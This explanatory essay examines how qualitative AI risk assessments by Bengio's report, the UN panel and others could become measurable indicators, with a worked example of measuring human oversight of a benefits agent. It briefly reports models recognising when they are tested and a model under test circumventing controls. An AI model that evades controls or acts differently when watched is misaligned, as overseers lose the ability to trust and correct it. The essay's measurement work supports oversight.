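# Turning qualitative AI risk assessments into measurable indicators for governments

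## What do scientific assessments of AI risk tell governments, and what do they leave unmeasured?

Governments follow inflation, air pollution and road deaths through indicators. An indicator is an observable quantity or graded category, measured by a stated method, that stands for something a government wants to track. For artificial intelligence (AI), an example would be the number of serious incidents that companies report to a regulator each quarter, under a fixed definition of "serious". Few indicators of this kind exist for AI. Much of what governments know about its dangers comes from scientific assessments, in which experts review the evidence on what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause. These assessments are mostly prose. Researchers, international bodies and some governments are now trying to convert that prose into indicators that officials can observe, compare over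 time and tie to a response.

Often nobody can observe the thing a government worries about, at least before it happens. The indicator then has to be a proxy, something that evaluators measure in its place. A model's mark in a written virology exam is a proxy for the help it could give someone who wants to grow a pathogen. A threshold is the value of an indicator at which a stated action becomes due. A rule that obliged a developer to add safeguards once a model scored 60% in that exam would contain one. (The 60% is an invented figure.)

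### Who writes the assessments

World leaders commissioned the older of the two main international assessments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The series began with an interim text, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February of that year. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, to an advisory panel with members nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and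 OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers weigh the comments and keep full discretion over the text, so a government can nominate a reviewer but cannot strike out a sentence. (The list of nominating countries in the 2026 edition includes China, India and Kenya. The United States does not appear on it.)

The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capability. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was in April 2026. The 2026 edition omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered.

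The United Nations General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by resolution 79/325 in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio also co-chairs this body, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July. It covers a wider range of subjects than the Bletchley series, with health, education, labour markets and human rights as well as security, but the resolution excludes military uses. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) promised the first comprehensive report for 2027. According to Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, the panel's next annual report will inform an intergovernmental meeting in New York in May 2027.

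The panel based its findings on agreement among its own members. The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa told the United Nations launch briefing that the members, appointed in February, wrote it in about a month and a half, and that the result is "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". In the same remarks, Ressa described the members as building "toward the center". An official who wants to use the text to gauge danger would want to know whether it reflects the members' minimum level of concern or the middle of their range of views. Consensus presumably removes the most reassuring claims as well as the most alarming ones.

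Neither body recommends policy. At the briefing, Bengio defended this by saying that when truth and preferences mix, "the truth gets distorted", and that this had happened to some extent in the political wrangling over the summaries of the UN's climate panel. An AFP reporter objected that the climate panel had spent years describing and explaining, and that it hadn't worked. Bengio answered that recommendations belong in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states negotiate, and that scientists remain free to campaign outside the panel. This division of labour explains why neither assessment sets thresholds, since setting one means choosing an action to tie to a number. It doesn't explain why indicators are missing, because scientists can measure something without saying what anyone should do about it.

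A third assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, came out in November 2026. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led its preparation for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The contributors came from Chinese companies and universities and from bodies such as the British Standards Institution. The text is a scholarly interpretation and does not represent any country's position. Unlike the other two assessments, it proposes responses to the risks.

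Agreement among the three documents is somewhat weaker evidence because they share people and sources. Bengio chairs the first, the *International AI Safety Report*, and co-chairs the group behind the second. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advised on the first and are members of that group. Both later documents cite the first for several of their claims.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio's two groups organise their advice around a problem they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve within months, while evidence about their effects takes longer to collect. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The United Nations panel emphasises the second risk, that the evidence may come too late to use. At the United Nations briefing, Bengio gave the example of a study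 of AI and jobs, which takes one or two years and so describes systems older than the ones in use when it appears.

The same delay affects the assessments. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025. The UN panel's numbers run through May 2026, and its next annual report should come about a year after that. One measure of AI capability in the preliminary report has been doubling every 4.6 months, and at that pace it would grow about sixfold in a year. The panel plans shorter thematic briefs between annual reports, which helps with the delay, but a brief on a chosen topic differs from repeating the same measurement at regular intervals.

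The dilemma between regulating AI too early and too late is a weaker argument for any particular measure than it sounds. It doesn't include an estimate of how much harm either mistake would do, so people who want to regulate now and people who want to wait can both appeal to it. The regulator of almost any new technology could also claim to face it. The United Nations panel concedes that governing under uncertainty is normal, but replies that AI is a special case because capabilities outpace regulation, a few companies build the most advanced systems, and some mistakes cannot be undone. That may well be right, but whether a given measure is premature or overdue still depends on how much harm would come from acting too early and how much from acting too late.

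A partial solution is to decide in advance which observations will trigger which measures, so that the dispute over what counts as enough evidence happens before the evidence arrives. Bengio and colleagues describe AI developers making promises of this kind, called "if-then commitments". For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, the developer adds security and monitoring. To apply such a commitment, someone has to specify which test results would count as meaningful help, and some findings in the assessments are much more useful for this than others.

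### What form the findings take

Some findings are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, and the United Nations panel reports that the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The rise is large, but no ministry is responsible for what the exam measures. CyberGym is closer to a recognisable danger. In each of its 1,507 tasks, an AI agent (a system that plans and acts on its own, using software tools) has to reproduce a known vulnerability in real software. The panel reports a score of 83.1% for preview models of 2026, compared with 66.6% for the previous generation and 22.6% a year earlier.

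An official can compare those three numbers with confidence but would still need more information to make a decision, because reproducing a known flaw differs from finding a new one and using it against a hospital. A capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI system can do a particular task, including a dangerous one, can come closer to a real attack. For example, evaluators put a model into a simulated company network and watch whether it takes the network over. Qiao and colleagues report that models have carried out multi-step attacks in such simulations, on explicit instruction and with no active defences in place. The risk also depends on who has the model and who is using it to defend. The UN panel notes that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, made 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, once it had advanced models to look for flaws. Bengio and colleagues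 cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but they leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. So the official does not know how much a higher score adds to the risk or, in the longer run, whether it adds to it at all.

Other findings are trends. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can now reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Such statements are based on a time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The UN panel reproduces estimates that this length doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since. A trend is more useful to a government than a single score because it helps it estimate how long it has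 to prepare.

The length of task an AI system can "reliably" complete depends on the success rate chosen. Qiao and colleagues chart the task lengths at which systems succeed only half the time. They repeat a warning from METR, which makes the measurements, that estimates beyond 16 hours are highly uncertain. The tasks come mostly from software, so an official in a health ministry would want to know whether the trend holds in other fields. The rate at which task length doubles also doesn't show at what length a system becomes dangerous, or in whose hands.

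Some assessments are verbal judgements. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They judge that current systems lack the capabilities to bring this about but are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. To act on this judgement, or to know when to stop relying on it, an official needs to know which capability, at what level and in which test, would reverse it.

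By November, Qiao and colleagues could cite incidents in which models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had affected real systems outside the test environment. The OpenAI model circumvented controls, while the Anthropic models had access to external systems because their test environments were misconfigured. The wording of the February judgement does not settle whether these incidents count against it. One can argue that they don't, because the developers regained control, or that they are just the sort of thing the judgement led people not to expect.

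A second verbal judgement concerns biological and chemical weapons. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Being unable to exclude this possibility does not establish a danger, and it is compatible with either a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance that the help would matter. That may be enough for a developer deciding whether to switch on a filter, because the filter costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. A government deciding how much to spend on controlling DNA synthesis would need at least a range for that chance, and some idea of how far the difficulty of getting materials still holds people back, which Bengio and colleagues say remains difficult to assess.

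The United Nations panel lists malicious use of biology and chemistry by non-state actors among the areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The panel writes that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed for such an attack, but that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, remain poorly understood. Officials can learn from this passage where to fund measurement, but it does not identify which study would reduce the uncertainty fastest.

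The panel also lists jobs, but for a different reason: measurements exist, and they disagree. Employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show effects near zero on employment, hours and wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions, though differences between the studies could also explain part of it. Both estimates are well made, but a labour minister in a third country has no rule for choosing between them.

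### What the assessors say about measurement

Bengio and colleagues look mainly at developers, twelve of which published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which capabilities or risks require which safeguards. Each one includes a decision about how much risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues find no established way to check whether that decision is sensible before a model is released. They add that the frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds found in sectors such as aviation and nuclear power.

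Bengio and colleagues use "threshold" for qualitative limits as well as numerical ones, so the word can mislead. OpenAI's framework separates a "High" capability, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, from a "Critical" one, which could introduce unprecedented new pathways. Two competent biologists could reasonably disagree about whether a pathway is new. Two smaller developers, xAI and Magic, state their limits as benchmark scores, but these are limits on capability, and the developers don't state how much harm a given score implies.

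Individual cases of AI-enabled scams and non-consensual intimate images are well documented, but Bengio and colleagues find only limited systematic data on how common or serious these harms are. They also list how to measure the severity, prevalence and timeframe of emerging risks among the gaps in the evidence. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote one of the report's forewords, similarly writes that risk management has "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps".

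The United Nations panel also counts over 40 types of AI governance instrument, from binding law to voluntary codes, and finds that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Some have no measurement tools. Others measure only inputs, such as money, training courses and new institutions. If a ministry reports 500 newly trained inspectors, for example, that figure doesn't show whether the inspectors prevented any harm. The panel warns that governance may become symbolic without effective measurement.

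Human oversight is the panel's best example. Almost everyone agrees that people should supervise AI agents, but the panel observes that nobody has yet operationalised this as a measurable requirement, which would mean specifying what observations count as evidence of oversight and how to make and score them. The panel in effect rejects checking only whether a human reviewer is present, because a reviewer at the end of a workflow, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. It says a requirement would have to set concrete expectations for intervention, reversibility and accountability. Indicators could include how often reviewers stop an action that they ought to stop, or what share of an agent's actions somebody can still reverse an hour later, though the panel does not propose such measures.

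Test results can mislead because models can memorise published answers and sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Access is also limited. Developers design most of the safety evaluations of their own systems, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. At the United Nations briefing, Ressa argued that giving official statisticians and independent evaluators access, while protecting users' privacy, would let them measure economic effects for which economists' forecasts now differ by a factor of ten.

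### Grades without numbers

Qiao and colleagues come closest to comparing different risks. They draw on safety evaluations, incident records and expert judgement, sort the risks of frontier AI into five areas, and describe the evidence for each area and how severe its risks are.

| Risk area | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents, growing fast; strong for cyberattacks and fraud | Substantial actual harm; incident numbers still rising rapidly |
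| Information integrity | False and synthetic content keeps spreading; detection is unreliable | Substantial actual harm, with a widening reach |
| Critical systems | More high-risk deployments; more risk of failure and overreliance | Increasing harm, potentially significant |
| Social cognition and structure | Effects on jobs, education and thinking are still emerging | Limited harm so far, accumulating over time |
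| Catastrophic and existential | Little real-world exposure; mostly capability evaluations and expert opinion | Actual harms emerging; potential consequences severe |

Separating evidence from severity helps readers avoid assuming that a catastrophe would be mild because the evidence about it is thin, or that fraud is the most severe risk because many cases are documented. But the table does not work well as a scale. Its severity column describes present harm in some rows and possible harm in others, and the first row relies on the number of incidents, which measures frequency. The wording also does not make clear whether critical systems rank above or below catastrophic risks. A graded category can serve as an indicator only if it has a stated method for assigning grades, so that a second team with the same evidence would assign the same grade.

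Qiao and colleagues set priorities using two other dimensions, urgency and potential consequences. They apply these to particular situations because a single risk area can contain both trivial and grave cases. Urgency depends on the harm already occurring, how fast it is spreading and how much time is left to intervene. Potential consequences depend on the harm's reach, duration and reversibility. Urgent but local harms call for rapid containment, while widespread harms that build up slowly call for long-term monitoring. Harms that are urgent, widespread and hard to reverse call for testing before deployment and a retained ability to intervene. All other cases go to routine management. The judgements are explicitly qualitative, with no quantitative thresholds for either dimension.

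There is a case for not setting numerical thresholds for the risk categories. Capabilities spread and safeguards improve, so a threshold set in November might be wrong by spring, or it might make a guess look precise. But without thresholds, two ministries can place the same wave of voice-cloning fraud in different categories without either making a mistake. The assessment also defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed limit on a model's size or the computing power used to train it. It uses more numbers for governments, assessing the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators.

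The difficulty is clearest in the instructions for when to change course. Qiao and colleagues write that a "concentration of similar incidents" should prompt a fresh look at a risk under routine management, but they do not say how many incidents make a concentration, or over what period. For the gravest risks, they want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, "with capability thresholds set in advance", but they leave it to others to set the values.

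## How is a descriptive finding turned into something that can be measured?

Qiao and colleagues advise acting on a "concentration of similar incidents". Before a ministry could choose a number for this, someone would have to decide what counts as an incident, what makes two incidents similar, and whose records to use. Social scientists have spent decades measuring ideology, democracy and media bias, which also can't be observed directly, and some AI researchers now borrow their methods.

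### From a concept to a score

The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published an influential account of the method in 2001, and *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to generative AI systems. The method starts with a background concept, which is the full range of meanings people attach to a term. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition that connects the term to observable things, and they list the indicators to record. They then build instruments, such as guidelines for labeling the data and rules for adding up the labels, and apply them to data to produce scores.

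Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as their running example. Taken broadly, this covers every group and every kind of insult. They narrow it to a few groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and to language patterns that researchers associate with demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The indicator for each pattern is the number of times it occurs in a piece of AI output, and the output's score is the sum of these counts. Somebody has to read the text to count the patterns, and the choice of reader matters. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know how such remarks feel, and crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) cost less but may need more training.

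Operationalisation usually means both defining a concept and building the instrument that measures it. Wallach and colleagues use the word only for building the instrument, to keep disputes about the definition separate from disputes about the instrument. A disabled person with no technical training can join a dispute about whether the definition of "demeaning" should include calling disabled people "inspirational". Few people outside the field can follow a dispute about whether the software adds up the counts correctly.

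Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often seem to go straight from a loose concept to a measurement instrument, which makes it hard to know what they have measured. For example, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models, relied on crowdworkers who had only a general definition of a stereotype, so each worker had to decide whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one.

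### How researchers check an indicator

Construct validity is the degree to which an indicator measures the concept it is meant to measure. Abstract concepts have no known correct values to check an indicator against, so researchers collect several kinds of evidence instead, of which Wallach and colleagues list seven.

Two kinds of validity, face validity and content validity, require a close look at the definition and the instrument. For face validity, someone asks whether both look reasonable. A colleague might notice, for example, that the instrument's patterns leave out common slurs. Content validity takes more expertise. Members of the groups concerned check whether the definition covers what matters to them, and an auditor checks whether the instrument follows the definition.

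Another four compare the scores with something else. Scores should resemble those from an established instrument for the same concept (convergent validity) and differ from scores for other concepts (discriminant validity). A measure of demeaning text that rises and falls exactly with negative sentiment is probably just measuring negative sentiment. The scores should also agree with what people already know, for instance that demeaning text is a common source of user complaints (hypothesis validity), and predict related facts outside the definition (predictive validity). Mathematics benchmarks have had problems with these checks because some of their scores correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with mathematical reasoning.

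The last kind, consequential validity, concerns what happens once people use the scores. For example, a company might use a measure of demeaning text to block such text and end up blocking disabled users who want help writing about their own lives.

Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive answer to how valid a measurement must be, but they want stronger evidence where the stakes are higher. They also want researchers to repeat the validity checks whenever an instrument is used in a new setting, such as when a government takes a test written for one country's hospitals and uses it in another's.

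Reliability is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result. It is usually checked by measuring the same thing twice or having two people score the same material independently. Reliability is separate from validity, and an indicator can be highly reliable but have poor validity. For example, two clerks counting the files that carry a supervisor's signature will agree almost perfectly, but their count won't show whether the supervisor read any of the files.

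### Human oversight, worked through

The signature problem is roughly the one that the United Nations panel describes when it writes that nobody has yet made human oversight of AI agents a measurable requirement. It is possible to make one for a particular agent. Suppose that a government agency uses an AI agent to administer housing benefit. The agent reads claims, asks for missing documents, and decides whether to pay, reduce, stop or reclaim the money. (The agency and all its figures are invented.)

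The agency first has to say which actions are serious enough to need a person. It might list stopping a payment, cutting one by more than a tenth, demanding repayment and referring someone for fraud. The United Nations panel advises assigning people to tasks that are highly uncertain, depend heavily on context, require ethical judgement or cannot yet be verified automatically. That is a reason to add any case in which the documents contradict each other, whatever the sum.

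Oversight then needs a definition. One candidate, based on results, is that the agency has oversight of the agent to the extent that trained officials with authority to overrule it prevent wrong high-stakes actions or reverse them before the claimant misses a rent payment. A lawyer might prefer a definition based on responsibility, in which a named person answers for each decision. The United Nations panel also lists accountability, so the agency would have to measure that separately or admit leaving it out.

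The easiest indicator to collect is the share of high-stakes actions that an official reviewed, because it comes straight from the log. If the agent took 80,000 actions in a quarter and labelled 12,000 of them high-stakes, and officials opened and approved or rejected 11,400 of those, the share is 95%. But an official who approves a file after nine seconds raises the share as much as one who spends twenty minutes on it.

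The share also depends on who does the labelling. If the agent wrongly files a repayment demand under routine correspondence, the demand drops out of the calculation and the share looks no worse. The agency can guard against this by having two people independently label a random sample of 200 actions. Suppose that they agree on 180: 20 that both call high-stakes and 160 that both call routine. Agreement of 90% sounds excellent, but most actions are routine, so two people labelling at random would agree often as well. Each of them called 15% of the actions high-stakes, and by chance alone they would agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 74.5% of the sample. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

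(0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

Researchers often treat a value around 0.6 as moderate to good. For this agency it should be a warning, because the two people agreed on only half of the 40 actions that at least one of them thought high-stakes. The definition of "high-stakes" needs more work before anyone publishes the 95%.

A more informative indicator is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Auditors add wrong decisions to the queue, and software holds them back so that no claimant loses money if a reviewer approves one. (Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.) If reviewers reject 42 of 60 planted errors, they catch 70%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 80%, so a rise to 75% in the next quarter would be weak evidence that reviewers had improved. With 240 errors, the margin shrinks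 to about six percentage points either way.

The agency can combine the two figures. If officials review 95% of high-stakes actions and catch 70% of the errors they review, they stop about 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% of wrong high-stakes actions, and about a third get through. The calculation assumes that unreviewed actions are no more likely to be wrong than reviewed ones, and that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The second assumption is weaker, because auditors can plant only mistakes they have thought of, while the agent's own mistakes may come with a fluent and plausible justification. Planting many errors may also make reviewers more alert than usual. The agency also has to report the share of correct decisions that reviewers blocked, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

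Neither of these figures is much help against a sudden failure. Suppose a faulty update has the agent sending 50 repayment demands a minute. The agency then needs to know how long it takes to stop the system, measured from an official's order to the agent's last action. The United Nations panel notes that agents increasingly direct other agents, so the measurement should continue until those have stopped too. If stopping takes 12 minutes in a drill, the same delay in a real failure would let 600 more letters go out. But a drill doesn't measure how long the agency takes to notice the failure. That might take two days, and then it hardly matters whether stopping takes two minutes or twelve. Stopping the agent also doesn't recall the letters, and it may delay payments to people whose claims were in order.

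To turn any of the three into an indicator that a second team could reproduce, the agency would have to write down something like this:

| | Actions reviewed | Planted errors caught | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | % of high-stakes actions that an official decided before they took effect | % of planted errors rejected, with % of correct decisions rejected | Minutes from the order to the last action by any agent involved |
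| Sampling | Every logged action; two people relabel 200 a quarter | 240 a quarter, spread at random over offices, shifts and types of decision | Four unannounced drills a year, one at night and one at peak load |
| Baseline | First full quarter of operation | The same officials' catch rate on decisions by human caseworkers | First drill |
| Data holder | Agency; the national auditor can read the raw log | Auditor, who keeps the list of errors from reviewers and the developer | Agency's technical staff, with the auditor watching |
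| Review date | After 12 months, or when the agent gains new powers | After 6 months, since reviewers may learn to spot the plants | After each major update |

The baseline for planted errors probably matters most. If officials catch 70% of planted errors but only 65% of the errors that human caseworkers make, the agent has not weakened oversight. The agency can then use its existing records to test whether the catch rate is a valid measure. If it is, offices with higher catch rates should have fewer of their decisions overturned on appeal, and officials with more time per file should catch more errors. If neither is true, the catch rate probably measures only how well officials spot planted errors.

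If the agency could use only one of the three measures, it should plant errors, because the catch rate is closest to the definition. The share reviewed is useful mainly as an input to the combined figure, since publishing it alone would reward officials for clicking through reviews faster.

### What "likely" means

Many findings in scientific assessments are about things that have not happened, and writers often describe these with words such as "likely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, gives such words fixed meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the version below.

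| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so an author who uses it is not ruling out 95%. Canada's national climate assessment uses the same terms, and the note to its figure *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report* adds that the categories have "fuzzy boundaries", so the difference between 65% and 67% means little.

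Confidence has its own scale, from very low to very high, and depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. It can be high or low whatever the likelihood. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can say with very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not. An expert on AI and biological weapons might call an attack in the next five years very unlikely but have low confidence in that estimate, because hardly any relevant data exist. A government should treat low confidence as a reason to pay for better evidence, not as a low probability.

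Defining the terms does not ensure that readers interpret them as defined. From 2009 on, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from the climate panel's reports and asked what probability they thought the authors meant. People consistently gave answers closer to 50% than the panel's definitions, taking "very likely" to mean something less likely than intended and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. Their interpretations also varied with their views on climate change. A later study in 24 countries found the same shift toward 50%. Putting the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", helped. An AI assessment could easily adopt this practice now.

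Bengio and colleagues' finding about novices and biological weapons includes no likelihood, so an editor who enforced the scale would send it back.

For catastrophes, though, the climate panel's scale is too coarse at low probabilities. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both one chance in a hundred and one in a billion, and for an event that could kill millions, how much a government should spend depends on that difference. Mastrandrea and colleagues recognized this problem and encouraged authors to report on the tails of a distribution, with numbers where possible, because an improbable outcome can matter a great deal when it is large or irreversible. For AI, the numbers would have to come largely from experts' estimates of harm, which have their own problems.

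### Questions with a date and a rule

People can check a probability only if they agree beforehand on what counts as the event happening. The United Nations panel writes that if recent progress continues, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. To turn this into a forecasting question, someone has to replace "soon" with a date, "days" with a number of hours and "complete" with a success rate, and name a source for the answer. The question could be "Before 1 January 2028, will METR publish an estimate that an AI system completes software tasks of 40 working hours at a success rate of 80%?" It also needs a resolution rule for deciding the answer, including in awkward cases, such as if METR stops publishing or decides that its tasks are too short to support such an estimate. The second case is quite possible, given METR's warning about anything beyond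 16 hours.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) sets out dozens of pages of rules for determining the answers to forecasting questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute puts these questions to a panel of 339 experts, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of prediction. One question asked for the highest score that any AI model would reach on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The research group Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, supplies the answer. If Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute will commission a test on the April 2025 version, and if that is impossible, at least three outside specialists will decide. The institute may also adjust or disqualify a score if a model has trained on the problems.

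Bengio and colleagues used this forecast in their 2026 edition, reporting that experts saw a 50% chance of AI models reaching 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. They describe the problems as undergraduate-level, which understates their difficulty. According to the question the experts answered, a quarter of the problems are near the level of a top undergraduate, half need serious graduate training, and the rest need a specialist.

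The United Nations panel gives the best score in 2026 as 88%, so models passed the median expert's forecast for 2030 more than four years early. This doesn't prove that the experts forecast badly, since events should exceed a well-judged median half the time, and about a quarter of the experts did expect a score of 90% or more by 2030. One question is also almost worthless as a test of a forecaster. It takes roughly 150 independent questions even to distinguish someone whose "70%" events happen 70% of the time from someone whose "70%" events happen 60% of the time. But an official can see that the median forecast underestimated the pace of progress on this question, and by how much, which would have been impossible if the experts had written only that mathematical ability would "improve substantially by the end of the decade".

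Benchmark scores are also easier to forecast than real-world effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts from 421 people with what happened that year. Most of them were early in their careers and expected fast progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They did worse on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, where they expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. Their forecasts of real-world effects were further off. They expected the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", and it did. Governments care more about weapons than about mathematics problems, so accurate benchmark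 forecasts offer them only limited reassurance.

The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from its framework, so the question could no longer be answered. Any question tied to a company's own categories carries this risk, and so would a legal duty that a government tied to them.

A resolution rule can also give an answer that doesn't match the event it is meant to settle. Murphy and colleagues asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems, by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. In September 2026 AI solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, as Quanta Magazine reported. Under the resolution rule, however, the answer is "yes" only if there are credible reports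 from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require at least two years to pass after publication before it will consider a solution. Unless the institute comments sooner, the answer for 2027 will be "no", even though AI solved the problem in 2026. This is a failure of construct validity, because the question partly measures how fast a prize committee works.

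A question's wording can also mislead the people who ask it. Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match when that year ended. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which they reported as the average expert's probability of a rapid scenario, but that is a different quantity. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would pick "rapid" and most would pick "moderate", the answers would average 23%, yet no expert would think rapid progress at all likely to be the panel's verdict. The pseudonymous blogger titotal pointed out the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its text, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

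### Four scenarios for 2030

A forecasting question covers one outcome, but a government also needs to understand how capabilities might develop together. Bengio and colleagues therefore used scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Bengio writes in his foreword that they added the scenarios and forecasts to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote the scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, using evidence available up to October 2025.

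If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 can quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they make things up and need detailed instructions and review. If progress slows, they are useful assistants for well-defined tasks that take hours or days. If it continues at its recent pace, they do many kinds of professional computer work that would take a person a month, while people set the direction. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own, though robots still mostly lag behind human workers.

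Hobbs and colleagues make their scenarios easier to check than most. They score each one on nine OECD capability scales and give the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. In the scenario where progress stalls, for instance, the best systems in mid-2030 succeed at least half the time on software tasks of up to 4 hours and web navigation tasks of up to 4 minutes. These figures assume that progress stops at double the task lengths estimated for 2025. The doubling is a convention rather than a finding, but it gives readers something to compare with later measurements. METR's warning about the longest tasks suggests that systems have already passed four hours. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

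The OECD's four scenarios carry no probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues consider all four plausible, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of AI progress. The scenarios range from almost no change to machines that outperform people at most mental work, and an official with one budget can't prepare equally for both extremes. Officials can't take the missing probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, because its three scenarios are defined differently and, as titotal showed, its percentages weren't probabilities of those scenarios.

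Some forecasts that Bengio and colleagues report are more useful for planning because they are conditional. In one pilot study, superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024, while AI forecasting experts gave 20%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the condition that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. A government could watch for that condition and would know in advance roughly how much more seriously to take the possibility of such rapid progress if the condition were met.

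### What a definition leaves out

Many experts distrust this process, with some reason. Someone who calls the oversight of a benefits agent inadequate may be thinking of officials who are afraid to overrule a system their managers paid for, or of claimants who give up before they appeal. The definition in the housing-benefit example covers neither. Wallach and colleagues accept that measuring an abstract concept means choosing which of its meanings to keep. They also show how arbitrary the choice can look in practice. To measure how often a model repeats its training data, researchers have to decide whether a match must be 30 or 50 tokens (words or parts of words) long to count. That threshold can change the result, even though it isn't what people worried about privacy or copyright had in mind.

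Nobody can check an undefined judgement. If two inspectors visited the benefits agency and one called its oversight adequate and the other inadequate, no observation would show either of them wrong. Nor could anyone tell a year later whether oversight had improved. A written definition at least lets people see what is missing. Anyone who reads the definition for housing benefit can object that it ignores frightened officials, and the agency can add an anonymous staff survey. Without a written definition, an inspector could make the same omission and others would have no way to see it.

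Precise definitions also help show what experts disagree about. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Because everyone had the same question, date and resolution rule, most of that disagreement was presumably about AI. If they had been asked whether AI will be "transformative", some of it would have been about what the word means. Careful drafting doesn't always prevent misunderstanding, and Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI tutoring in schools from their analysis because so many participants had misread it.

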